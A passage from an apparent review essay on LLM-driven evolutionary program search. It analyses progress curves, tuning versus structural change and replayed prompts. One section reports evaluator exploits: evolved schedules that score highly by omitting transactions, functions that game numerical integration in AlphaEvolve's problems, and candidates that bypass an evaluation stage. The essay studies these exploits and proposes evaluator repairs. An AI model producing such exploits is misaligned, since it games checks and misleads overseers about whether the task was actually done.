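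A second regression is less circular. It uses the *local refinement rate*, the fraction of valid offspring that beat the parents in their prompt, whether or not they set a record. It also includes one-shot ability and average edit size, and it explained 36.7 per cent of the variance. The refinement rate had a coefficient of 0.528. Before Zhang and colleagues added this rate, larger edits went with worse final scores, with a coefficient of −0.329. Adding it brought that coefficient to −0.024. Larger edits seem to have lowered scores mainly because they were less likely to improve on the parents.

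Zhang and colleagues also intervened in the search by replacing a growing fraction of one model's offspring with offspring from a model that had similar one-shot ability but refined programs less reliably. Final scores fell sharply on a 60-city route problem and on bin packing, and less consistently on writing prompts for summarization. This is stronger evidence that refinement matters than the regressions are, although the researchers acknowledge that swapping the model changes other things too.

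Even the steady gains became rarer over time. In a regression with 3,570 data points (one per generation for each model on each task), the chance of a breakthrough fell by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation, or about nine generations, further into the run. Independent draws would also produce new best scores less often as a run went on, so this decline alone doesn't mean that the models were producing fewer new ideas.

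It is uncertain how far these results extend to current systems. The models range from GPT-3.5-turbo to DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the strongest models now in use. A run of 30 generations is also too short to capture some late jumps, such as the one in round 438 of a circle-packing run by Xing and colleagues.

The tasks also differ from program search. Four of the eight evolve city routes or written prompts, two evolve single equations, and only the two bin-packing tasks evolve an algorithm.

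### Early gains and late records

The timing of gains is clearer in an application of OpenEvolve to automated planning. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) ran it with Kimi K2.5 for 100 iterations in each of seven planning domains. The planner looks for an optimal sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering packages by truck. The evolved program selects groups of facts about the problem, which the planner uses to estimate its distance from the goal.

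In all seven domains, most of the gain came within the first five iterations. The best program appeared at iteration 9 in Satellite, but at iteration 50 or later in the other six, and as late as iteration 99 in Transport. Measured by share of the total gain, the late improvements were refinements and any jumps came early, although Phung and colleagues call the latest improvements breakthroughs.

The early rise partly reflects how basic the starting program was, since it just put each goal fact in its own group. The rise may also reflect what the model already knew, since several of the domains are standard benchmarks. Phung and colleagues suggest disguising the domains' names to test how much the model relies on having seen them before.

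The late records are only weak evidence that gains kept accumulating. If the programs were independent draws, at least six of the seven domains would still have their best program at iteration 50 or later about 7 per cent of the time. The score also depends partly on the planner's measured search time, which can vary between tests of the same program, so a very small late record could be due to variation in timing.

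The size of a rise in score was a poor guide to how many test problems the evolved program solved. The score rose most, by 0.484, in Miconic, an elevator-scheduling domain, but the evolved program there solved only 4 of 30 test problems, compared with 20 for the best standard method. In Satellite the score rose by just 0.009, and the evolved program solved 16 of 30, tying the best standard method. Groups of one fact each, like those in the starting program, solved only 5.

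### How agents change the curve

An agent that experiments before submitting a candidate can combine many small trials into one visible step. *AgenticEvolve* measures this effect by comparing two versions of the same system. In both, a persistent agent runs each of three islands, but only the full version lets the agent write and run experiments, up to ten before each submission. The heuristic-design tests covered online bin packing and scheduling jobs on ten machines, with three small models and five runs per setting.

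The search with experiments pulled ahead within the first ten evaluations. In five of the six task-model pairs, it matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 evaluations, although OpenEvolve's runs had 180 iterations.

The first submission in one bin-packing run illustrates the source of the early gain. The agent first generated 400 test sequences of items and found that bins with too little room left for any item accounted for 58 per cent of the wasted space. It then wrote a rule based on how much space each bin would probably waste eventually, and tuned 13 numbers in that rule. Its first candidate, submitted after ten experiments, reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.553 to 5.392 per cent. Runs with the same model ended at 4.46 per cent on average, so this submission accounted for more than half of a typical run's total gain. The gain is a jump when progress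 is measured per evaluation, but the tuning behind it may well have been gradual.

The contrast is sharper in an equation-discovery problem from the same work. The correct formula contains a wave whose frequency the standard fitting routine usually misses. Agents that could run experiments scanned many frequencies before submitting anything, and two of the three islands had the exact formula in their first submission. Without experiments, an agent had to test frequencies through formal submissions, starting at its 54th and reaching the required precision at its 107th. A progress curve would show this search as a single step in the first case and as some fifty submissions in the second.

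Plotting the score against cost removes some of the difference between AgenticEvolve and OpenEvolve on the heuristic tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash on bin packing, an AgenticEvolve run cost $4.48 and an OpenEvolve run $0.69, and the two curves nearly coincide over OpenEvolve's cost range. Much of AgenticEvolve's steeper start with that model therefore comes from not counting its experiments. With the other two models, AgenticEvolve reached OpenEvolve's final quality for less than $0.20, while a complete OpenEvolve run cost between $0.64 and about $3, so the experiments made the search itself more efficient.

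### Whether the findings conflict

The studies mostly measure different things, and their units alone could explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | One step on the curve | Steps per run | Rises it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | a committed version | 40 | the five largest |
| Zhang and colleagues | a generation, usually of ten candidates | 30 | any new best |
| Phung and colleagues | an iteration | 100 | any new best |
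| *AgenticEvolve* | an evaluation, after up to ten experiments | about 90 | the average best score |

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a breakthrough covers each of the five jumps in the attention kernel and every smaller improvement between them. Chen and colleagues describe the sizes of improvements within one run, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare how often improvements occur across models. A run can have frequent small improvements and a few large ones, so both findings could hold for the same data.

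Model strength may still matter. Zhang and colleagues found that weaker optimizers had occasional breakthroughs followed by stagnation, while stronger ones improved more regularly. If that pattern continued, the strongest models would produce the smoothest curves. The attention-kernel run used a much stronger model than any of theirs and still advanced in steps. But it also had a different unit and a much harder target, since experts had already pushed attention kernels close to hardware limits. To isolate the model's role, researchers would need to run older and newer models on the same kernel and record every attempt.

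The shape of the curve can also vary between tasks within one system. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a language model writes the first programs for a set of abstract grid puzzles, and an ordinary genetic algorithm then evolves them. Progress on some puzzles came suddenly after several flat generations, while progress on others came in smaller steps. The genetic search found four additional correct programs, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations, so a limit of 30 generations would have missed three of them.

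Replaying a jump can help show whether it was luck. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and sent each original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs differed from the original ones but reached a median of 76 per cent of their scores, which Pelleriti and colleagues take as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible. However, a parent program may already have scored more than 76 per cent of the new best, in which case a replay at that level would be worse than the parent. The fraction of the gain over the parent that the replays recover would be a better measure.

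## What changes in the programs as scores rise

If a replayed prompt leads to a different program with a similar score, the score alone doesn't show what the search gained when it first reached it. The new best program may contain a better method, or an old method with better numbers, and a best-so-far curve rises the same way in both cases. The difference matters over a long run because adjusting a handful of numbers soon stops raising the score, while a new method brings new numbers to adjust.

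### Structure and settings

It helps to write a program as *p* = *s*(*θ*). Here *s* is the program's structure, meaning the steps it carries out, and *θ* is its settings, the numbers inside those steps. In the invented circle example, program D nudges the centres and keeps the nudges that help. That is its structure, and the size of a nudge is a setting. Suppose a later candidate, E, passes the centres to a numerical optimizer instead, and its setting is a limit on the optimizer's steps. These scores are invented too:

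| Program | Score with the model's first guess | Score with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.598 | 2.621 |
| E | 2.570 | 2.634 |

Tuning D adds 0.023 without any new idea. Replacing a tuned D with a tuned E adds another 0.013 from the change in structure. But an ordinary search scores each program only with the numbers the model guessed, so E scores lower than D and may never get the tuning that would put it ahead.

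Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, works out when this happens. Let *θ*₀ be the model's guess and let

*L*(*s*) = max f(*s*(*θ*)) − f(*s*(*θ*₀)), with the maximum taken over all settings *θ*,

be the score that a structure loses through that guess. A search that compares untuned scores prefers the worse structure whenever the better one's loss exceeds the other's by more than the difference between their tuned scores. In the table, E loses 0.064 and D loses 0.023. The difference of 0.041 is larger than E's real advantage of 0.013, so the search keeps D.

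Gallego found that a policy's score before tuning can be misleading in Cleanup, a simulated game in which agents must divide their time between collecting apples and cleaning a river. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed one policy that scored −0.10 with its original numbers, the lowest of the proposals, but 0.582 after tuning, the highest. Choosing by untuned scores led to a different policy, which reached at most 0.480. *MadEvolve* (2026), a system for evolving algorithms in cosmology, tunes the numbers in new candidates for this reason, within a limited budget.

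The distinction between structure and settings isn't sharp. Setting a penalty weight to zero switches off part of a program, and a threshold can decide which of two methods runs. How much tuning can change a program therefore depends on which numbers it contains.

### One hundred iterations in detail

Pelleriti and colleagues have the most detailed data on how the two kinds of change contribute. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of 100 iterations from four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX, and GEPA, which gives the model written lessons from earlier attempts). The runs used five models, mainly a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, including circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The other ten are past contest problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site.

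The dataset contains each candidate's full source code, parent, prompt and score. The accompanying software, EvoReplay, can rerun a program, change its numbers or send its prompt to a model again.

On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs were already large at the start and hardly changed in size.

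The median mathematical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through its budget. If the programs were independent draws, the median of some 60 runs would fall between 37 and 63 per cent of the budget 95 per cent of the time. So something was accumulating in these runs, though it can't be identified from the timing. The median contest run found its best program at 49 per cent, about as expected from independent draws, and some of the gains on contest problems disappeared on private tests.

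Pelleriti and colleagues describe the usual run in both domains as a jackpot followed by a flat stretch. This description fits the mathematical runs poorly, since half of them found their best program in the last quarter. They also treat the short lineages, a median of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems, as a sign of inefficiency, but choosing parents at random would produce lineages about as long.

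### Nine kinds of edit

To see what the edits did, Pelleriti and colleagues read samples, grouped them into nine types and had a language model label every edit in the dataset.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | only numbers or configuration values | a different cooling rate in a random search |
| Local refinement | a detail inside an existing routine | a bonus for positions near the boundary |
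| Architectural change | a core part of the method | a formula replaces a scan over many graph sizes |
| Composition | a new component joins the existing ones | an extra way of altering a plan |
| Efficiency | the same result at lower cost | a partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | a defect | a check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | a component disappears | removal of a final shaking phase |
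| Refactor | the layout of the code, not its behaviour | a definition moves to an earlier line |
| External dependency | the libraries the program imports | an optimizer that uses JAX, a numerical library |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, while the types most likely to beat their parent were rarer. Of the roughly 10,500 edits, 104 changed an external library, 464 were efficiency edits and 1,075 were architectural changes. Compared with other edits, the odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for library changes, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. If one in five of the other edits beat its parent, these ratios would correspond to success rates of about 47, 29 and 28 per cent.

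In Pelleriti and colleagues' data, tuning was the most common label among edits in general, and it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best. External libraries were over-represented among the new bests by almost the same factor, 1.34, and efficiency edits by 1.49. Tuning must therefore also be the most common label among the new bests. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that most gains come from a few rare types of edit. However, two thirds of edits have more than one label, so some of the credit may belong to other changes.

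Another problem with the odds ratios is that any rise over the parent counts as an improvement, even if the parent didn't work. Several of the published examples seem to be cases of this. The refactor moves a type definition ahead of the code that uses it, which shouldn't affect the score of a working program, but the score rose by 9,248. An unrelated edit in another run on the same contest problem gained 9,252. Most likely, both parents had failed and each gain is just the score of a program that runs. In the JAX example, the edit at iteration 94 replaced a placeholder comment with a complete optimizer, which is closer to writing a new program than to improving an old one.

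The highest odds ratio, for edits involving external libraries, is also the least reliable. When one of the researchers relabelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, the two sets matched exactly in 74.5 per cent of cases, but agreement on external libraries was poor. These edits still deserve attention, because the late jump in the circle-packing run described by Xing and colleagues came when the model first called SciPy's optimizer, in round 438.

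### Deleted lines that return

Many edits also bring back old code. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. In one Heilbronn run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, and then deleted and restored it again.

The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this growth is automatic, because the stock of deleted lines only gets larger, which gives each new line more chances to match one. It is also unclear what the 30 per cent includes. Pelleriti and colleagues define a restored line as an identical copy, but their appendix also includes lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. Their software can leave out numerical changes, according to its documentation (Pelleriti,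 Nelaturu and colleagues, *EvoReplay*), so a stricter count should be easy to produce.

The share of changed lines that returned with different numbers also varies with how the model submits its changes. On one contest problem, this share was 20 per cent when the DeepSeek reasoning model wrote edits and 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program. Part of this difference may arise because a full rewrite changes more lines.

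Pelleriti and colleagues treat restored code as wasted effort and suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted. That seems worth trying, but restoring a line can also be the right way to undo a mistake. They expected the model to restore more code just after a new best score, as the search adjusted the surrounding lines, but found no such pattern in 26 runs. Comparing scores would be more informative. If edits that restore code improve on the parent program's score as often as other edits do, much of the apparent waste is ordinary trial and error.

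### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

If late gains come mostly from better numbers, a tuning method should be able to replace the late iterations. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on 36 programs from the middle of runs. For each program, they asked a language model once for up to eight numbers worth tuning and a range for each. They then tuned the numbers with *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. Each program got 24 evaluator calls, the first eight with random settings. The median program had six adjustable numbers.

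Let *s*₀ be the structure of the mid-run program. Pelleriti and colleagues define the *tuning gap* as

Δ(*s*₀) = (final best score of the run) − max f(*s*₀(*θ*)),

with the maximum again over all settings. They estimate the second term by the best of the 24 scores. A gap of zero or less means that tuning the old program does at least as well as continuing the search.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. It can lower a score because the 24 attempts don't necessarily include the original settings. Pelleriti and colleagues compare 15 tuned programs with the final best score of the run each came from. Thirteen matched or beat that score, and the median difference across all 15 was 0.025 in favor of the tuned programs. On a Heilbronn task, the search reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

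This is striking because tuning needed only one call to the language model, while the median run used 134. The size of the effect is less certain, since 13 successes in 15 cases is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent, and the other 21 programs might have done worse. Some of the gain may also come from letting the program compute for longer, because the optimizer could raise iteration limits and numbers of restarts by a factor of five or ten. Noise in the evaluator could also make the best of 24 attempts look better than the original. Evaluating the unchanged program 24 times would show how much of the gain is due to this noise.

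The comparison is also uneven, because it tunes the mid-run program but not the final one. Suppose the circle-packing run reached program D midway and ended with a half-tuned version of program E that scores 2.615. Tuning D raises its score to 2.621, so the tuning gap is −0.006 and the late iterations seem to have achieved nothing. But E has the better structure, and tuning it too would raise its score to 2.634. The 13 cases show that tuning could have replaced the late iterations, but those iterations may still have found better structures.

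In one of Gallego's comparisons, tuning alone clearly wasn't enough. On the hardest version of the Cloudcast data-transfer task, tuning a hand-designed program brought the cost to $317. An ordinary search with Gemini 3.5 Flash reached $213, and a search that tuned each new structure before evaluating it reached $169. Tuning doesn't seem to have made up for the weaker hand-designed structure. A mid-run program is a better starting point because it already contains the structure the search has found, which probably explains much of the difference from EvoTrace.

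Tuning also helps less when the rest of the search is better. Across Gallego's policy tasks, it added roughly 10 to 20 per cent to a simple search that always kept the best program, but only 5 to 10 per cent to GEPA.

### Sending the same prompt again

Pelleriti and colleagues replayed each of 36 prompts ten times to test whether a gain depended on one particular program. The replays reached a median of 0.76 of the original score, almost always with a different program. For the median prompt, all ten replays produced a program that ran and that the evaluator accepted.

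Some shortfall is inevitable because a program becomes the new best by scoring unusually well, so another draw from the same prompt will usually score lower. The best of the ten replays would be more useful than the median for a search that makes many draws.

Pelleriti and colleagues published details of four events:

| Event | Median replay score ÷ original score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, iteration 68 | about 1.00 | replays closely matched the gain |
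| Second autocorrelation inequality, iteration 79 | 0.96 | replays went back to the parent |
| Circle packing, iteration 32 | not given | half of the replays failed |
| Heilbronn, iteration 100 | 1.11 | the original had lowered the score |

In the autocorrelation case, the replays went back to the parent, so they recovered none of the gain but still got 96 per cent of the score. In the Heilbronn case, the replays beat the original because the original had made the score worse, so the 36 events can't all be new bests.

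Pelleriti and colleagues call the gains reproducible in structure, though not in wording. The scores can't establish that, since programs with quite different methods may score alike. Applying the edit labels to the replays, or comparing the methods by hand, would test the claim directly. The replays do show that a successful prompt usually leads to a range of working programs, so which one enters the record is partly a matter of luck.

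### Longer searches and other tasks

Other studies also find that searches narrow as they go on. In Zhang and colleagues' 30-generation runs, strong models gradually concentrated their candidates near good solutions, while weaker ones kept drifting. Unusual candidates were more likely to set a new best score only while the search stayed concentrated.

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, observed the shift towards tuning more directly, in agents working on machine-learning competitions. They had a language model classify the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B in a search that always expanded its best solution. The share of classified behaviour that considered fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75 per cent early in a run to about 25 per cent at the end, while the share that adjusted the current approach rose from about 15 to over 50 per cent. In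 a run with GPT-5 on images of diseased leaves, the agent found an unusual approach within its first few attempts, then refined it without progress, getting the same accuracy six times in a row. But these runs completed at most ten attempts, so they are even less informative about long searches than EvoTrace.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) suggests the opposite. It combines a model trained for machine-learning engineering with a long evolutionary search, and 85.0 per cent of the gain on validation data came from steps that improved a working program or combined two of them. The paper attributes this to continued structural improvement in the solutions. But these steps include any made after the first working program, which could be most of the search, and an improvement step can change numbers as well as structure. The figure shows that the first working program was far from the best one, but it doesn't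 show how much of the gain came from new methods and how much from tuning.

Structural changes may not always come before changes to settings. *TIDE* (2026), a system that tunes the numbers in its heuristics separately, chooses automatically among several kinds of edit. After a phase of simplifying the code, it chose both structural changes and changes to numerical weights more often in iterations 10 to 12, near the end of the run.

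The 200-iteration runs by Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps helping on the Heilbronn problem, while on their other four tasks a fresh program does almost as well. In EvoTrace, tuning also brought its largest gain on a Heilbronn task, so many of the helpful edits may have been changes to numbers rather than to the program's structure.

The seven-day attention-kernel run described by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence of structural change late in a search. The register change in version 33 was closer to a change of setting, but it seems to have helped only because version 30 had reordered the work, so at least in this case, a structural change created something new to tune.

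That pattern is one way gains could continue over thousands of iterations. A fixed structure with six adjustable numbers can't keep improving for long, and if 24 evaluations are enough to find most of the benefit, a search that only retunes should soon level off. To keep rising, a run would need new structures, or new components with their own adjustable numbers. The growth in constants on EvoTrace's mathematical tasks is compatible with new components being added, but runs of 100 iterations are too short to show how far this goes.

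The slow gains that Surina and colleagues found over 22,400 samples could have come from better program structures or from tuning. To find out, researchers could take the best program at several points in a run of that length, give each the same tuning budget and plot the tuned scores. If the tuned scores kept rising, the search was still finding better structures. If they stayed level while the original scores rose, the late gains came mostly from tuning.

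## Score gains that exploit gaps in the evaluator

A new structure or a better setting counts as progress only if the evaluator rewards the task its designers had in mind. If *g*(*x*) measures, on the same scale as the score *f*(*x*), how well program *x* does the intended task, then

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *e*(*x*),

where *e*(*x*) is the evaluator's error for that program. The best-so-far score can rise through either term, and a search that keeps the highest of many scores will tend to collect programs with large positive errors.

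Some of this error comes from *overfitting*. An overfitted program does the intended task but performs better on the evaluator's tests than on others of the same kind, whereas an evaluator exploit doesn't do the task. Scoring a program on new tests usually shows which it is. An overfitted program's score drops, while an exploit's stays the same because the same flawed rule applies to the new tests.

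*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the common failures in searches for better computer systems, along with programs that ignore a constraint. In one of its case studies, some candidates scheduled database transactions with a method too slow for the stated time limit, so they solved an easier problem than the one the researchers had set.

### The missing transactions

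Oved and colleagues documented in detail an exploit from their forty-run comparison. In the transaction scheduling task, each program has to order three workloads of 100 transactions, and a shorter schedule gets a higher score. The evaluator checks that the returned list is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100, so a program can raise its score by leaving transactions out.

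| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in forty runs | Schedule length | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Two of the forty AdaEvolve runs ended this way. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

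The OpenEvolve case is harder to spot than a suspiciously high score of 21,277, because its 4,973 is only 13 per cent above EvoX's best. On a progress curve, the gain would look the same as one from a better scheduling method.

The exploit also distorts the averages. If both of the exploiting AdaEvolve runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is below the average of either other strategy. AdaEvolve's first place in the single-run ranking would then come entirely from two runs that scheduled almost nothing. For the other 38 to match EvoX's average, the second exploiting run must have scored less than about 7,700. Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their tables so the results would be comparable with earlier work.

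An exploit this large also makes the rest of the curve uninformative. A complete schedule would have to be shorter than 46, about a fifth of the length of EvoX's best, to set a new best score, so the curve would stay flat even if the complete schedules kept improving.

The task comes from a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, who argue that systems problems suit this kind of search because solutions are easy to verify. For example, they say it is easy to check whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. The transaction benchmark lacked a nearly identical check. This gap doesn't seem to explain their own best scheduling result, a schedule 34 per cent shorter than the best earlier method's, because the algorithm they published for it starts with the full list of transactions and only changes the order.

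They did encounter an exploit in another project, which evolved code for detecting failures in systems of several cooperating AI agents. Some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline and scored highly without doing the full task. Such exploits are therefore not limited to the scheduling benchmark, although a single example is little evidence of how common they are.

### One run or forty

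Two exploits in forty runs suggest a chance of about 5 per cent per run, so a batch of *k* runs has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of containing at least one.

| Runs in the batch | Chance of at least one full exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |

These figures are rough because they are based on only two events. The underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 17 per cent per run, which would put the figure for ten runs between 6 and 84 per cent.

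Oved and colleagues see the exploit as a reason to make more runs, because a study with one to three runs would probably have missed the flaw. That is reasonable if someone then inspects the best programs. If no one does, more runs make the published result less reliable, because the best of forty runs very likely uses the exploit even though 95 per cent of runs do not.

The table shows the effect of making more runs. All forty runs had the same limit of 200 iterations, so we can't infer from the count of two what would happen in a run of 2,000 iterations.

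### Contest programs on private tests

Overfitting is easier to measure than exploits when a task has a second set of tests. The AtCoder problems in the EvoTrace dataset have a public set, which the search could use, and a private set, which decides the contest. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 pairings of a run and a problem, spread over the four search systems, on the private tests.

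Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On the contest problem ahc024, public scores rose for both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

These data are good evidence that public scores can mislead, but there are too few to rank the systems. Thirty pairings is only seven or eight per system, so 30 per cent may be two or three problems. With 40 possible combinations of system and problem, a typical one can't have had more than one run, and ShinkaEvolve might well do better on ahc024 in a second attempt.

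A narrow set of tests makes overfitting worse. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the resulting rules did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

Something similar can happen in mathematics when the tests cover too small a range. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find sets of numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes of around a billion, it found sets that slightly beat the growth rate of the best known general construction. The scores were correct, but the mathematicians concluded that the advantage arose because the sets were relatively small, and that it would become negligible as they grew. Larger tests might not have helped, because the relevant terms change so slowly with size.

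### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. They attribute some loopholes to evaluators that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere, and others to unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some experiments.

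The first problem of their project had such a loophole. The task was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the system "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

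Numerical integration samples a function at a finite number of points and estimates its values between them. If a function were very small at those points and large elsewhere, for example, the evaluator would underestimate its area, divide by too small a number, and return too high a ratio.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This should close the loophole, because the area of such a function is a finite sum and the evaluator can find its smallest overlap with a shifted copy by checking a finite number of shifts. Those checks are enough because the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width. They did not report trying the restriction on the original problem, but it worked well on related ones.

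On other problems, they guarded against errors in several ways:

| Problem | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials that stay nearly the same size on a circle | the evaluator samples too few points and misses the extremes | a finer grid after the search |
| Kakeya needle problem: overlapping triangles with a small total area | the area calculation is wrong | a separate estimate from dense sampling |
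| An uncertainty principle for functions | rounding hides a change of sign | a slower evaluator with exact fractions |
| Kissing numbers: spheres that touch a central one | the spheres overlap very slightly | a mathematical argument that an exact arrangement exists nearby |

In the polynomial problem, sampling error always favours the candidate. One version asks for a polynomial whose smallest value on the circle is as large as possible. The smallest value among the sampled points can never be below the true minimum, so a coarse grid can only inflate the score. A search that tries many candidates is likely to find some whose low points fall between the samples. The check on a finer grid was therefore important for catching them.

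An unexpectedly good score can also be real. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues had believed was the complete answer. When they examined the polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. After correcting this, they proposed two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. An evaluator that rejected any score outside the expected range would have discarded these results.

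### Whether longer runs find more exploits

Georgiev and colleagues' phrase "always eventually" suggests that a long enough run will find a loophole if there is one, but they don't give the number of runs or how long each took. Oved and colleagues count exploits per run, not per iteration. Cheng and colleagues estimated how common different failures are from 420 traces judged by a language model, but overall shares wouldn't show whether exploits become more frequent as a run continues. So none of these studies measures how exploit frequency changes with the number of iterations.

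The full scheduling exploit appeared twice in forty runs of 200 iterations, or about once per 4,000 iterations. If every iteration were equally likely to produce it, a single run of 2,000 iterations would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, the same as ten runs of 200.

But the timing of the two cases doesn't fit a constant rate very well. Oved and colleagues found that the best split of AdaEvolve's full budget was 38 runs of 40 iterations. If only one of the two runs had found the exploit by iteration 40, using 38 of the forty runs would have missed it 5 per cent of the time, and using all forty would have been clearly better. So both runs had probably found it in the first fifth of the budget. At a constant rate, the chance of both finding it that early is only 4 per cent. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they don't suggest that late iterations were more likely to produce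 the exploit than early ones.

The rate could still increase with run length on other tasks. With the scheduling flaw, dropping even one transaction can shorten the schedule a little, so selection could lead from a complete schedule to an almost empty one through a series of small gains. OpenEvolve's best program looks like an intermediate stage. Longer runs would give this process more time. Finding an exploit that the model has to write in one step would depend more on the number of attempts than on the number of successive rounds.

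The share of runs whose best program is an exploit could keep growing even if new exploits became rarer during a run. Once an exploit scores higher than any correct program can, only a higher-scoring exploit can replace it as the best result.

A direct measurement would need every candidate's code and a repaired evaluator. Researchers could then rescore the candidates and plot the share of runs that had produced an exploit by each iteration. EvoTrace would be suitable, although its runs are short.

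### What evaluator repairs can and cannot do

A simple check that each list contains all 100 transactions would fix the scheduling task. The check takes almost no compute and would reject the best programs from both AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Applying it to the old logs would also give a corrected ranking of the programs already found. However, only new runs could show what the affected runs would have found without the flaw, because their later candidates may have descended from programs that dropped transactions.

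Cheng and colleagues recommend combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests designed to expose shortcuts. The evaluator also has to make full coverage a condition for any score, because a simple average of the signals could still rank the exploit first. For example, if EvoX's best program scored 1 for speed and 1 for coverage, its average would be 1. AdaEvolve's program would score 4.85 for speed and 0.01 for coverage, which averages 2.43.

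More exact evaluation slows the search. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with evaluators that take little compute and using more accurate ones later. If the accurate check comes only at the end of a run, it will remove false records, but the search may already have used most of its budget on them. Checking every new best score as it appears would avoid much of this waste, and should take little extra compute because new best scores are rare.

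Private tests detect overfitting as long as the search never selects on them. If researchers repeatedly choose runs or settings by their private scores, those tests gradually become part of the selection. Private tests also miss an exploit when the private evaluator has the same flaw as the public one, so the scheduling exploit would pass on any number of new workloads.

Known limits can reveal some exploits that specific checks miss. The proven limit of 0.411 made the false scores in the overlap problem obvious. For transaction scheduling, Cheng and colleagues used a simulator that gives statistical bounds on schedule length. Such a bound might have exposed a length of 46, but probably not OpenEvolve's 200. Small exploits like the one behind the 200 may be found only by reading the program or recalculating its result independently.

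A set of runs without exploits is only weak evidence that an evaluator is sound. If a flaw produces an exploit in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will contain no exploit.

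## How far long runs move programs from the model's usual output

A search can end somewhere nobody expected even with a sound evaluator, if it selects hard enough for long enough. Language models learn mostly from text and code that people wrote, so their answer to a plain request usually looks like something a person might have written. That is some reassurance to anyone worried about *extreme optimization*, the pursuit of a single score far beyond the range of ordinary solutions. Repeated selection might take the reassurance away. The argument goes like this:

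1. In every round, the model writes from a prompt containing programs that the system selected for their scores.
2. Selection compounds, because each round starts from what earlier rounds achieved.
3. The best-so-far score keeps rising over a long run, which shows that the compounding happens.
4. So the final program lies far outside what the model would write from the bare prompt, meaning the task description without any earlier results.

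The claim about prompts is true almost by construction, because every candidate is a sample from the base model given its prompt unless the run also trains the model. But in a problem like circle packing, an evolved program can call a numerical optimizer to find the coordinates. The resulting arrangement can be far better than any the model could write down directly, even if the program is quite ordinary. A single independent sample that calls the same optimizer gets the same benefit.

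The claim about rising scores is the weakest, because the best score also rises as more programs are sampled independently from the model. Only a comparison with independent samples can show whether the gains from selection build on each other. Testing the conclusion that long runs move programs far from the model's usual output also requires a definition of "far".

### Three measures of distance

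Distance from the model's usual output can mean at least three things:

- how many independent samples it would take to match the final program's score
- how much selection has changed the probabilities of the programs that come out, which statisticians call *divergence*
- how much the program's methods differ from those in programs the model writes without selection

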